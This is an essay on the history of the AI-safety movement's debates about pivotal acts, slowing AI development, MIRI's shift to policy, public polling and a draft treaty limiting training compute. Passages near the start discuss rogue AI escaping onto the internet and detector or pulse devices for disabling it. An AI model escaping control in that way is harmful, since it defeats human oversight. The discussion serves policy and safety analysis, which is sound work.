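Critch supported developing ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he did not want AI companies to be the ones preparing to use these methods.

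Some readers thought he had mistaken a more pessimistic forecast for a fallacy. One wrote that supporters of pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about AI. Telling these supporters that the United Nations should shut down dangerous projects is no use, this reader argued, if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Another thought most supporters would admit that a pivotal act was unlikely to work, but would consider regulation even less likely to. This reader suspected that the libertarian background of some of the field's founders was partly responsible for these low expectations of regulation, and wondered whether governments were really as slow and incompetent as they assumed.

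A critic also questioned Critch's second premise, asking why the first safe AI would have to shut anyone down. The AI might instead develop vaccines against engineered diseases, deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, or help rivals reach agreements. This would work only if defence can keep up with attack, and the critic conceded that attackers often have the advantage.

### Could many institutions do it together?

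In his June follow-up, Critch proposed a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example was a worldwide "immune system" for AI. Companies would make the internet far more secure, and several states would install devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse if they appear to be running a rogue AI. He acknowledged that the coordination problems would be very difficult and did not claim that people would solve them. He still thought this process would be safer than one laboratory acting alone, because it could happen gradually and would frighten others less.

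Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the world dictatorship that operated these devices, and whether it would kill political leaders who refused to have their countries' computers monitored. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. He thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

The other commenters found more gaps. A detector that reacted quickly would shut down ordinary computers, while a cautious one would miss a clever AI, and every software update would give attackers another way in. One engineer thought people could protect a simple, isolated system against hackers, but did not know what signs of a rogue AI it should look for. He also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia. If those countries had not agreed to the plan, they might mistake a pulse for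 an attack.

A comment defending pivotal acts objected to treating the whole idea as villainous. Its writer would have welcomed a process if that was the plan most likely to succeed, but expected the first AGI system to destroy the world within a few years unless something stopped it. The writer argued that adding committees would slow the most careful project at the worst possible moment, and compared this to the FDA restricting COVID-19 tests, where the lack of tests did much more harm than the tests themselves. The writer thought it was a good idea to slow the whole field in 2022, but not to slow a careful team that was about to use its AI.

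Yudkowsky was right that spreading the work among several institutions does not make it less coercive. If one country refuses to take part, somebody still has to force it to or leave a gap. But Critch's warning about intentions applies whether or not governments are competent, because a rival that hears about a plan to destroy its computers has a reason to race. According to Critch, the most successful AI companies had all rejected such plans, so the idea of a pivotal act had more influence on how MIRI thought about alignment than on what those companies intended.

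### Why so few people tried to slow AI down

Grace thought the field was strangely unwilling to consider trying to slow the development of dangerous AI, which she saw as a less extreme way to stop it. She imagined a conversation in which some people propose to design a perfectly good, godlike AI. They work on it for fifteen years, find it too hard and give up. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they object that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but aren't delusional.

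Grace agreed with a LessWrong user, lc, that there had been something close to a taboo on the subject. The taboo was not complete, since many people said that nobody should actively speed AI up, and some discussed moving researchers to safer kinds of work or coordinating a slowdown shortly before someone deployed a dangerous system. But she had not seen any serious discussion of slowing AI now. She warned that she knew only part of a large community and that people in Washington might have had different conversations.

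Alexander took up the question in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, and said it was the one readers asked most often about his AI posts. He imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was like that because two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest AI developers.

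His main worry about a campaign against AI companies was that it would most harm those capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI build a superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build one in 2044. Regulation could restrain Facebook but not China, so he added a third possibility in which China built one in 2048.

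Alexander admitted he had made up the dates. If the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, researchers might use the extra thirty years to improve alignment so much that even careless companies would adopt their methods. His argument therefore depends on how long the delay would be and who would benefit from it.

This argument depends much less on the belief that regulation is useless. Alexander pointed out that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He could imagine an alliance of trade unions, privacy campaigners, conservatives who distrust technology, and people worried about unfair algorithms. He also considered limits on training data, official safety standards, and a law allowing only three big companies to research AGI, very slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated that last idea, but he would accept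 it if nothing else worked.

When he told people who worked on AI policy that an agreement with China seemed "really hard," they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. Grace similarly complained that people welcomed enormous technical challenges but treated political ones as a reason to give up.

Byrnes feared that regulation would turn AI researchers against the safety field, and he had the same worry about personal confrontations. He imagined someone blaming an AI researcher for hastening the apocalypse, inviting him to join the opposition to knowledge and progress, and being told to go away. Byrnes thought such confrontations were useless and damaging. This is a good argument against insulting people, but a weaker one against a law, which could restrain researchers even if they refused to change their minds.

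Others feared that warning governments about AI could prompt them to build it. An official who hears that AI could give its owner enormous power but also escape its owner's control might believe only the first part. He might then start a secret military project, which would be harder for outside researchers to influence than a company. The physicist Leo Szilard provided a precedent in 1939, when he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, although Germany never came close to building a bomb.

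Fear of a military race could justify keeping quiet about AI only while governments had not noticed it. By the time Alexander wrote, China's leaders were already describing leadership in AI as essential to national security. A warning about loss of control might have been more useful to such a government than silence, because its officials already wanted the technology but may not have heard why they should fear it.

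### Friends in the AI companies

People who worried about AI had helped create the companies they would have had to oppose. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to make AI safe, and some of its safety researchers later left to found Anthropic. Alexander wrote that most of the money in Anthropic's $580 million funding round had come from rationalists and effective altruists who believed in its commitment to safety.

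Some founders of AI labs had hoped to prevent a race. Alexander speculated that DeepMind had wanted to gather the best researchers in one careful organisation, which could then take its time. Hassabis had talked about pausing near superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could study the system. But OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind, and Alexander admitted that he had never fully understood why OpenAI's founders created it.

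The friendship between alignment researchers and AI companies had practical benefits. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, which outside critics would not have had. They were also willing to discuss a common policy on publishing dangerous results. If alignment researchers ever wanted a law that the companies could support, the companies could help draft it. Alignment researchers also needed recruits, most of whom would come from university departments and open-source projects where people liked AI research. Alexander feared that a campaign to stop this research would make alignment researchers as unpopular there as environmentalists are among Texas oilmen. He described the case for turning against the companies as "pretty slim".

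He and others described this as a choice between cooperating and defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace rejected the comparison. She argued that asking for caution could serve AI researchers' interests too, since most of them don't want to destroy the world and many agree that AI might do so. She also denied that they had a moral right to endanger everyone else. She did not see why anyone should call it cooperation if safety researchers had to stay silent while the companies went on building dangerous AI.

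Grace accepted that companies might retaliate. But she thought people should then say "we might get punished", since "defection" suggests that safety researchers would be doing something wrong. She thought the word could also make a quarrel more likely, just as someone who describes time with friends as cheating on their partner may lead the partner to feel hurt by something harmless.

She also noticed that when people kept asking what "we" should do, they meant only the AI safety community. Even if a campaign by alignment researchers would betray their friends, a campaign by trade unions or foreign scientists would not. Alignment researchers with jobs or friends at AI companies could have left the campaigning to others.

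Grace's argument is a better response to the charge of disloyalty than to the practical risk that a safety team could lose access to a company's models. That access is useful, but its value depends on whether the team can change what the company does. People who had founded, funded or joined these companies had personal reasons to believe that a safety team could.

### The people who worked on policy anyway

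The field always included people who studied politics. Shulman wrote a paper on arms control and the intelligence explosion in 2009, several years before he helped model the race between developers. In the paper, he considered how competition between states could increase the danger and what might help them cooperate. MIRI also published a long survey of possible responses to AI risk, in which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed regulation and relinquishment alongside technical proposals.

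Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute did more of this work. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity then distributing money from Elon Musk, awarded Bostrom $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy and policy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, later led the institute's programme on the governance of AI. His 2018 research agenda for the subject covered how AI might affect the balance of power between states and how states might verify an agreement. In 2021 the programme became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, so it continued after Bostrom's institute closed in 2024.

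Policy work could also attract more money than MIRI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $55 million to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises American policy-makers. This was more than three times what it granted MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy after leaving MIRI and went on to lead its grantmaking on AI policy.

Most of these people were researchers and advisers who seldom tried to organise voters or pass a law against building dangerous AI. When Alexander asked people in the field what their plan was, some thought somebody else was working on it and others suggested it might be secret. He respected their work but could not see many breakthroughs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related criticism, that the field excluded the public by design. Its members relied on long technical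 blog posts, money and private meetings with researchers, executives and policy-makers. This approach may suit people who distrust voters more than officials, or who simply know more officials than campaigners.

### Was distrust really the reason?

The best evidence that distrust mattered comes from what SIAI's leaders wrote when they were choosing their strategy. Yudkowsky argued against regulation in 2001 and 2003, and in a 2008 chapter he explained why he preferred plans that needed only one capable group. Because he gave these reasons at the time, they were not excuses invented years later for failing to campaign. But he had wanted to build AI before he had any of them, so he might have chosen technical work anyway, even if his reasons were sincere.

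There are several other plausible explanations. The table shows what evidence would support each one.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Distrust of politics | People with similar skills but more faith in governments chose policy work more often |
| Talent for mathematics and programming | People continued technical work after they came to think a treaty was feasible |
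| The belief that AI was far away | People moved into policy when their forecasts became shorter, even if they still distrusted governments |
| Little public interest | Early campaigners tried to find an audience and failed |
| Charity law | Budgets or legal advice show that charities wanted to lobby more than the law allowed |
| Hope of benefiting from AI | People opposed even a temporary pause that they expected to work |

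Skills must have mattered a great deal too. LessWrong's readers included far more programmers than lawyers or officials, and most of them could contribute to a mathematical problem sooner than they could persuade legislators. The work was also enjoyable. Grace described the project of understanding minds well enough to create new ones as deeply interesting, and thought people would find it hard to feel that they shouldn't take part. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that the focus on technical alignment had been a good influence on the movement, but noted that its members were usually enthusiastic about decision theory and the foundations of agency, not machine learning itself. If distrust of politics had been their only motive, they might have spent more time on the systems that companies were building.

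The belief that AI was decades away helps explain why there was no draft AI law in 2005, since legislators rarely act on such distant dangers and nobody knew what the technology would look like. It does less to explain why hardly anyone was building the support that a later law would need, because anyone who expected AI in thirty years and agreed with Yudkowsky that political change is slow had a reason to start early.

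Public interest was small. AI companies were openly trying to build AGI by the late 2010s, and few governments seemed concerned. A campaign would have had few allies, but it's hard to know whether it would have failed, because so few people tried. Grace could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist in a shop gave her a long speech on the dangers of AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her enthusiastically. These are anecdotes, and someone who agrees in conversation won't necessarily vote on the issue, but they count against the assumption that only an intellectual elite could understand the argument.

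Charity law is the weakest explanation for the lack of political work. American charities may not support candidates, but they may do some lobbying. A charity that spends $1 million a year can opt into rules that let it spend $175,000 of that on lobbying, with up to a quarter of the $175,000 going to urging the public to contact legislators. Most policy research does not count towards the limit. The law allowed much more political work than the field was doing, though a large foundation or a small institute might still have been wary of legal trouble.

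The hope of benefiting from AI is harder to dismiss, partly because people may not admit to it. Grace noted that a delay could mean death for people alive today who hope AI will cure ageing, even if it makes little difference to later generations. Others were grateful for what technology had already done and disliked appearing to side with the Luddites. Grace also suspected simpler motives, such as discomfort at obstructing other people's projects. Many early rationalists were transhumanists, so these hopes could have made technical solutions attractive even to those who thought governments were competent.

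Alexander and Muehlhauser shared some of these doubts but did not draw the usual conclusion from them. Alexander had libertarian instincts, but he still considered very strict regulation, and his objections were mainly about China and the less careful companies. Muehlhauser expected leaders to handle AI badly, but he spent years paying people to help them handle it better. Doubts about leaders' competence can lead people to become government advisers, unless they also believe that good advice will make no difference.

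Distrust therefore explains MIRI's strategy better than it explains the whole field's. Yudkowsky ruled out the main alternative to technical work because he doubted both the competence of governments and the prospects for coordination, and he said so repeatedly. Many people who joined later may simply have taken up problems that suited their skills and that MIRI and the AI companies had made available. The reluctance to campaign for a slowdown seems to have come more from doubt about coordination and from ties with the companies than from a belief that officials were stupid.

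It is hard to tell from later changes of mind whether these doubts had steered people towards technical work. In the early 2020s, people began to expect advanced AI sooner, the public started to notice AI, and many alignment researchers lost hope. Any of these changes could have pushed people towards politics, and Ngo attributed part of the move away from technical work to the loss of hope. Private emails and funding decisions from before 2020 would be better evidence than memoirs, especially if they recorded someone rejecting a policy project that had money, willing staff and a clear legal route.

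## What changed minds between 2022 and 2024?

People who had chosen technical work because politics looked hopeless might reconsider if they lost hope in the technical work, found that the public would listen to them, or came to believe that states could act. People at MIRI first lost hope in the technical work, then were surprised in 2023 to find that the public would listen. MIRI's leaders never became confident that states would act.

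### Losing hope in alignment

In September 2021, nine months after MIRI admitted that its latest research had largely failed, Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous guests in an online chat that MIRI later published. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and blamed technical difficulties more than social ones. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, he expected somebody else to build AGI within about two years, before the leaders could align a machine powerful enough for a pivotal act.

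A guest replied that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could decide not to build the machine. Yudkowsky had once written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but he thought Earth "was never going to go down that route". So he called the problem technical partly because he had already ruled out the political solution.

Another guest asked about making the public afraid of this research. Yudkowsky asked what a delay would achieve if everyone still died. He also feared that officials would respond with a government AGI project, and he considered governments "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. The guest pointed out that public disapproval had slowed genetic manipulation of humans. Yudkowsky answered that it had also driven the science abroad and blocked the good uses along with the bad.

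On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His despair was real, although the title was a joke. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the argument as saying that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of its survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a log scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. This reasoning can justify working on a plan that will almost certainly fail, provided the other plans are worse. Ladish found the slogan depressing but did not dispute the goal.

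In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a LessWrong writer asked how hopeless alignment had to look before people should recommend other work. The writer accepted that MIRI might sensibly stick to what it did best, but pointed out that it hadn't told everyone else to try something different, though it could have.

### Why not talk the researchers out of it?

On 5 April 2022 lc, the LessWrong user who had complained of a near-taboo on slowing AI, compared the problem to Israel's efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also presses its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages Iranian facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. Telling an Israeli strategist that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not change his mind, because every year without an Iranian bomb is worth having.

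Many LessWrong readers thought AGI was more dangerous than an Iranian bomb, and some also expected alignment research to fail. lc could not understand why these people weren't trying to talk researchers at companies such as DeepMind out of their work. lc thought that people who were more pessimistic about alignment should spend more time trying to delay AGI.

lc had tried this on EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that built large language models and released them to everyone. Many of its members already agreed that AGI was dangerous. After about an hour of polite argument in the group's chat, some admitted that publishing one of their results had been a mistake. The group later did more alignment research, but it had already mentioned such plans, and lc did not know whether the conversation had made any difference. Commenters doubted that the method would work at DeepMind, where far fewer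 people shared these fears.

One critic objected that Iran is a single country with a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, while any number of companies could hire AI researchers and buy chips. lc answered that only a few organisations were making real advances, but conceded that "we're doomed" if computing power became the only obstacle. Campaigners for a treaty later took the opposite view, that AI would be easier to control if progress depended on computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

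Another commenter had argued against bans for years. They had compared AI to a world in which the only experts on climate change worked for oil companies, and had concluded that safety researchers should win over the industry before antagonising it. Two things changed the commenter's mind, and neither required more trust in governments. A new forecast put AGI at around 2030 instead of 2040, and the commenter came to doubt the old assumption that bans would become easier as AGI approached and the danger became obvious.

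lc's post scored 678 points on LessWrong, about twice as many as Yudkowsky's announcement. One reader wondered whether the consensus against slowing AI had ever been real, or whether people had kept quiet because they thought everyone else disagreed. If it was the latter, the field had been stuck in the sort of bad equilibrium that Yudkowsky described in *Inadequate Equilibria*, and a single popular post could do a lot to end it.

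A member of MIRI's staff later gave Kerry Vaughan most of the credit for opening up the public discussion that spring. The same person recalled that by December 2022 MIRI was already calling for a halt to work towards AGI, but mostly on principle, because it had no better idea than to say what it believed. MIRI became more optimistic about policy only in 2023.

### Grace's argument about ambition

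Grace published her essay on slowing AI on 22 December 2022. Her idea of slowing down included spending less on AI, moving researchers to safer kinds of work, and halting some projects until somebody could show they were safe. She didn't claim to know which of these were wise. She thought a sensible first response to the idea was "probably", and that people had been answering "of course not" and changing the subject.

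Grace's strongest complaint was that the field was more ambitious about engineering than about politics. Alignment researchers hoped to design machines that could take over the world, make them acceptably safe, and finish before anyone else built a dangerous one. She saw no obvious reason to think that slowing AI down was much harder than that.

A mathematician who knows how to start on a proof but not on a treaty has a good reason to keep doing mathematics, but that doesn't justify a whole movement leaving politics alone. Partial success may also be worth more in politics than in technical research, since even a short delay gives researchers some time, whereas a method that almost aligns a superintelligence might be useless.

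Later reviewers on the Alignment Forum credited the essay with a great deal. One, who had hesitated over an early draft, noticed a "pretty large shift" around the time it appeared, as slowing AI became a much more common goal. This reviewer ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 but disliked much of the campaigning that followed, which was winning support by warning about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the effect on romantic relationships. The reviewer thought such arguments would justify stopping a large share of new technology, which they saw as the main source of human progress. They thought an alliance with people who held these views might still be worthwhile, but that its members could easily start to believe each other's arguments. Yudkowsky had expressed a similar worry when he wrote that politics turns arguments into soldiers.

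Another reviewer recalled suggesting to Yudkowsky in July 2021 that people should make dangerous research embarrassing. Yudkowsky replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer later came to disagree, because genetic engineering of humans could have become a glamorous field but did not.

None of these reviewers could separate the essay's effect from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the essay appeared. Grace's readers were reconsidering a slowdown while millions of people were discovering what AI could do.

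### The letters of 2023

OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer paused.

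Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs that would also apply to governments and armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Many readers took this as a call for violence, although he meant that states should enforce an agreement. MIRI's communications manager later called the wording a mistake.

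Yudkowsky had written the article because his friends told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard that AGI might kill everyone, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. In a podcast interview the next day, he said he had always assumed the idea had no popular support, and added, "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." He still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt his plan, and he still expected everyone to die.

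The interviewer asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't waited for GPT-6, when the danger might be plainer. He answered that companies might have built AI into everything by then, which would make it harder to stop. Algorithms would also keep improving, letting developers do more with the same computing power, so a limit imposed later would leave less time before AI became dangerous.

He also had a better answer to his own question about what a delay would be for. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years, but he hoped a long pause would let scientists find ways to make people more intelligent. MIRI has since confirmed that he and Soares want enhanced humans to work on alignment, because they think unenhanced people should not attempt it. This plan makes a delay more useful, but a pause of six months, or even several years, would probably be too short for it.

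On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. The statement proposed no policy, so the signatories did not have to agree on what to do. But after that it was harder for politicians to dismiss the fear of extinction as a fringe belief.

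### Did the public agree?

Within days of the TIME article, YouGov asked a very large sample of Americans about a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked about a pause again that spring in more neutral words. The Pew Research Center asked a broader question in the summer.

| Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
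| YouGov, April 2023 | The same | After a reminder that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for one: do you support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% in support |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | Do you support or oppose a pause on some AI research? | 51% in support, 25% opposed |
| Pew, summer 2023 | 11,201 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited, 36% equally both |

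The gap between 69% and 51% suggests that many people had no settled opinion and followed the cue in the question. But even in the less favourable poll, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by two to one, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier belief that the idea had no popular support.

The polls are weaker evidence of how much people cared. When Rethink Priorities asked which danger was most likely to wipe out humanity, only about 4% chose AI, and roughly ten times as many chose nuclear war. People can also support a pause in a survey without giving anything up. A politician would want to know how many of them would change their vote over it, or accept slower economic growth.

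A public debate may also have made some people less worried about AI. In Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI threatens human existence, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 61% of the audience accepted the threat afterwards, fewer than before. But the voting system failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Nobody knows how many people replied, so the drop may be random.

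### How officials responded

The day after Yudkowsky's article appeared, a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing and got a noncommittal reply. Officials took the subject more seriously as the year went on. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

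In December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum on the worst risks of AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the rationalists' slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. MIRI reported that senators and their staff listened and took notes, and that nobody at the institute would have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

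These senators were at least asking questions, which was a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's 2003 prediction that Congress would not understand how little it knew. MIRI could learn much less from this about whether rival states would keep an agreement. Governments gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley declaration, and Biden's order required companies to report large training runs, not to stop them.

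### MIRI changes its strategy

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon explained in January 2024 that MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would also explain the danger to a wide audience and continue some research.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI changed its strategy because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its efforts to reach the public had gone better than it expected. He called the difficulties of reaching and enforcing an international agreement obvious, and did not claim they had gone away. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had had much more hope of using an aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. Policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed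 even less likely to.

Some invented numbers show how little faith in governments such a change requires. Suppose that in 2017 a researcher gave technical work a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe and a treaty 1%. By 2022 she gives each 1%. By 2024 she gives technical work 0.5% and a treaty 2%. She should now work on a treaty, though she still thinks it has a 98% chance of failing. She is slightly more hopeful than she was in 2022 but much more pessimistic than she was in 2017. Even if her opinion of governments had not improved and she still gave a treaty 1%, she would have switched, because 1% is more than 0.5%.

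Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter at about this time, was careful to describe the institute as "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. In the comments on Bourgon's update, one defender of the strategy wrote that without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Someone with that view still distrusted government but feared a failure of alignment more, and real progress on alignment could make the distrust matter more again.

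The public's reaction surprised MIRI more than anything governments did. Its communications manager wrote in 2023 that ordinary people were far more receptive to MIRI's arguments than she and her colleagues had expected. They were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and had wrongly assumed that everyone else would react the same way. For years, many at MIRI had also believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only encourage people to build it faster. By 2023, so much money and attention was going into AI that staying quiet could no longer do much good.

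Better AI models pushed MIRI in the same direction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. A research programme that needed decades would not finish in time unless somebody slowed the companies down.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the change and recorded her dissent in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that it could achieve more by giving regulators and company leaders solid technical arguments than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to it. The commenter compared alignment to physics, which can look stuck until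 somebody finds the right concept: physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed they didn't need it.

In May 2024 MIRI explained why it would address the public as well as officials. Approaching policy-makers one by one took a lot of resources, and some of them could not judge its claims for themselves. But elected politicians want to please voters, so MIRI hoped that public demand could persuade them to regulate. Public choice economists had used this same desire to please voters to explain why governments regulate badly.

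The change lasted into 2025, when MIRI wrote in its fundraising appeal that donations had once paid for alignment papers and had more recently paid for its governance team's work and Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### People who had nothing to unlearn

Many of the people who called for a slowdown in 2023 had never shared the rationalists' distrust of politics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had changed his mind about AI rather than about governments, saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Most of the Americans who told YouGov that they supported a pause had probably never heard the claim that AI could not be regulated.

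Some people in the movement had hoped for such a change at MIRI for a while. One of them, who read MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoned that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down AI. The same reader wondered whether staff MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment would have the skills for politics.

Counts of signatures or poll answers mix newcomers with former sceptics, so they can't show how many people had stopped distrusting governments. Yudkowsky is the best-documented former sceptic, and the misjudgement he admitted to in 2023 was about the public, not governments.

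## What do the former sceptics now ask governments to do?

MIRI now wants an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, possibly for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), and MIRI's Technical Governance Team released a full draft that November. Other rationalists and their allies have backed more modest laws, some of which have passed.

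### The case for a treaty

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, including its makers, so it makes no difference which country or company finishes first. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want to outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, and they keep Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries should be willing to destroy rogue data centres. They take some hope from the Cold War, when many people expected a nuclear war. They think leaders avoided one partly because those leaders knew they would suffer from it themselves.

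Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. This is compatible with Bourgon's remark a year and a half earlier that policy work was very unlikely to save us, though it sounds more hopeful. A treaty might work if governments adopted it, even if they are very unlikely to do so.

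Readers don't have to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to want a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft, argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. They noted that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Soares wrote in his September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a risk of at least 10% had become a mainstream view among AI researchers. In Grace's simple game, however, a 10% risk still led to a race unless the players thought extinction was vastly worse than losing, so MIRI has to persuade leaders that it is, as well as that the risk is real.

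### Who would join first

The United States and China would start the agreement. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimated, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to bring other countries into the agreement or restrain them.

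They would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would run the inspections and adjust the technical rules. Each council member could veto the staff's decisions, and the council could act only by consensus. Members would not sell AI chips to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggested that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

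The vetoes make the agreement more acceptable to two governments that don't trust each other, but a serious quarrel between them could stop the council from doing anything. Scher and colleagues conceded that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They described a gradual route that would begin with joint declarations and emergency hotlines, then move to advance notice of large training runs. A government could take these early steps without giving up much, so taking them would be weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

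### Limits on training

To train an AI model, developers run an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The draft uses that number to decide what to forbid:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 operations would have to submit the code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an official list.

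The ban would start at a low level of computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and Biden's 2023 order only required developers to report runs above a hundred times the draft's limit. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit the number of training operations instead, which becomes a worse substitute as algorithms improve. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the treaty began would need only 10^24 about four years later, and the ban would no longer stop it. The transformer, the design behind modern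 language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

The draft also does much more to control the training of models than their use. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research substantially by themselves. If a model could do that, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked it to do, which is much more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described AI agents that could automate software tasks lasting hours. The longer governments wait, the less they can rely on monitoring training alone.

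### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. Members would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

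This is meant to prevent secret training. Authorities could look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers, but small clusters are harder to find. The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard hidden clusters are to find, along with the time a hidden cluster would need. The times are based on their assumption that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

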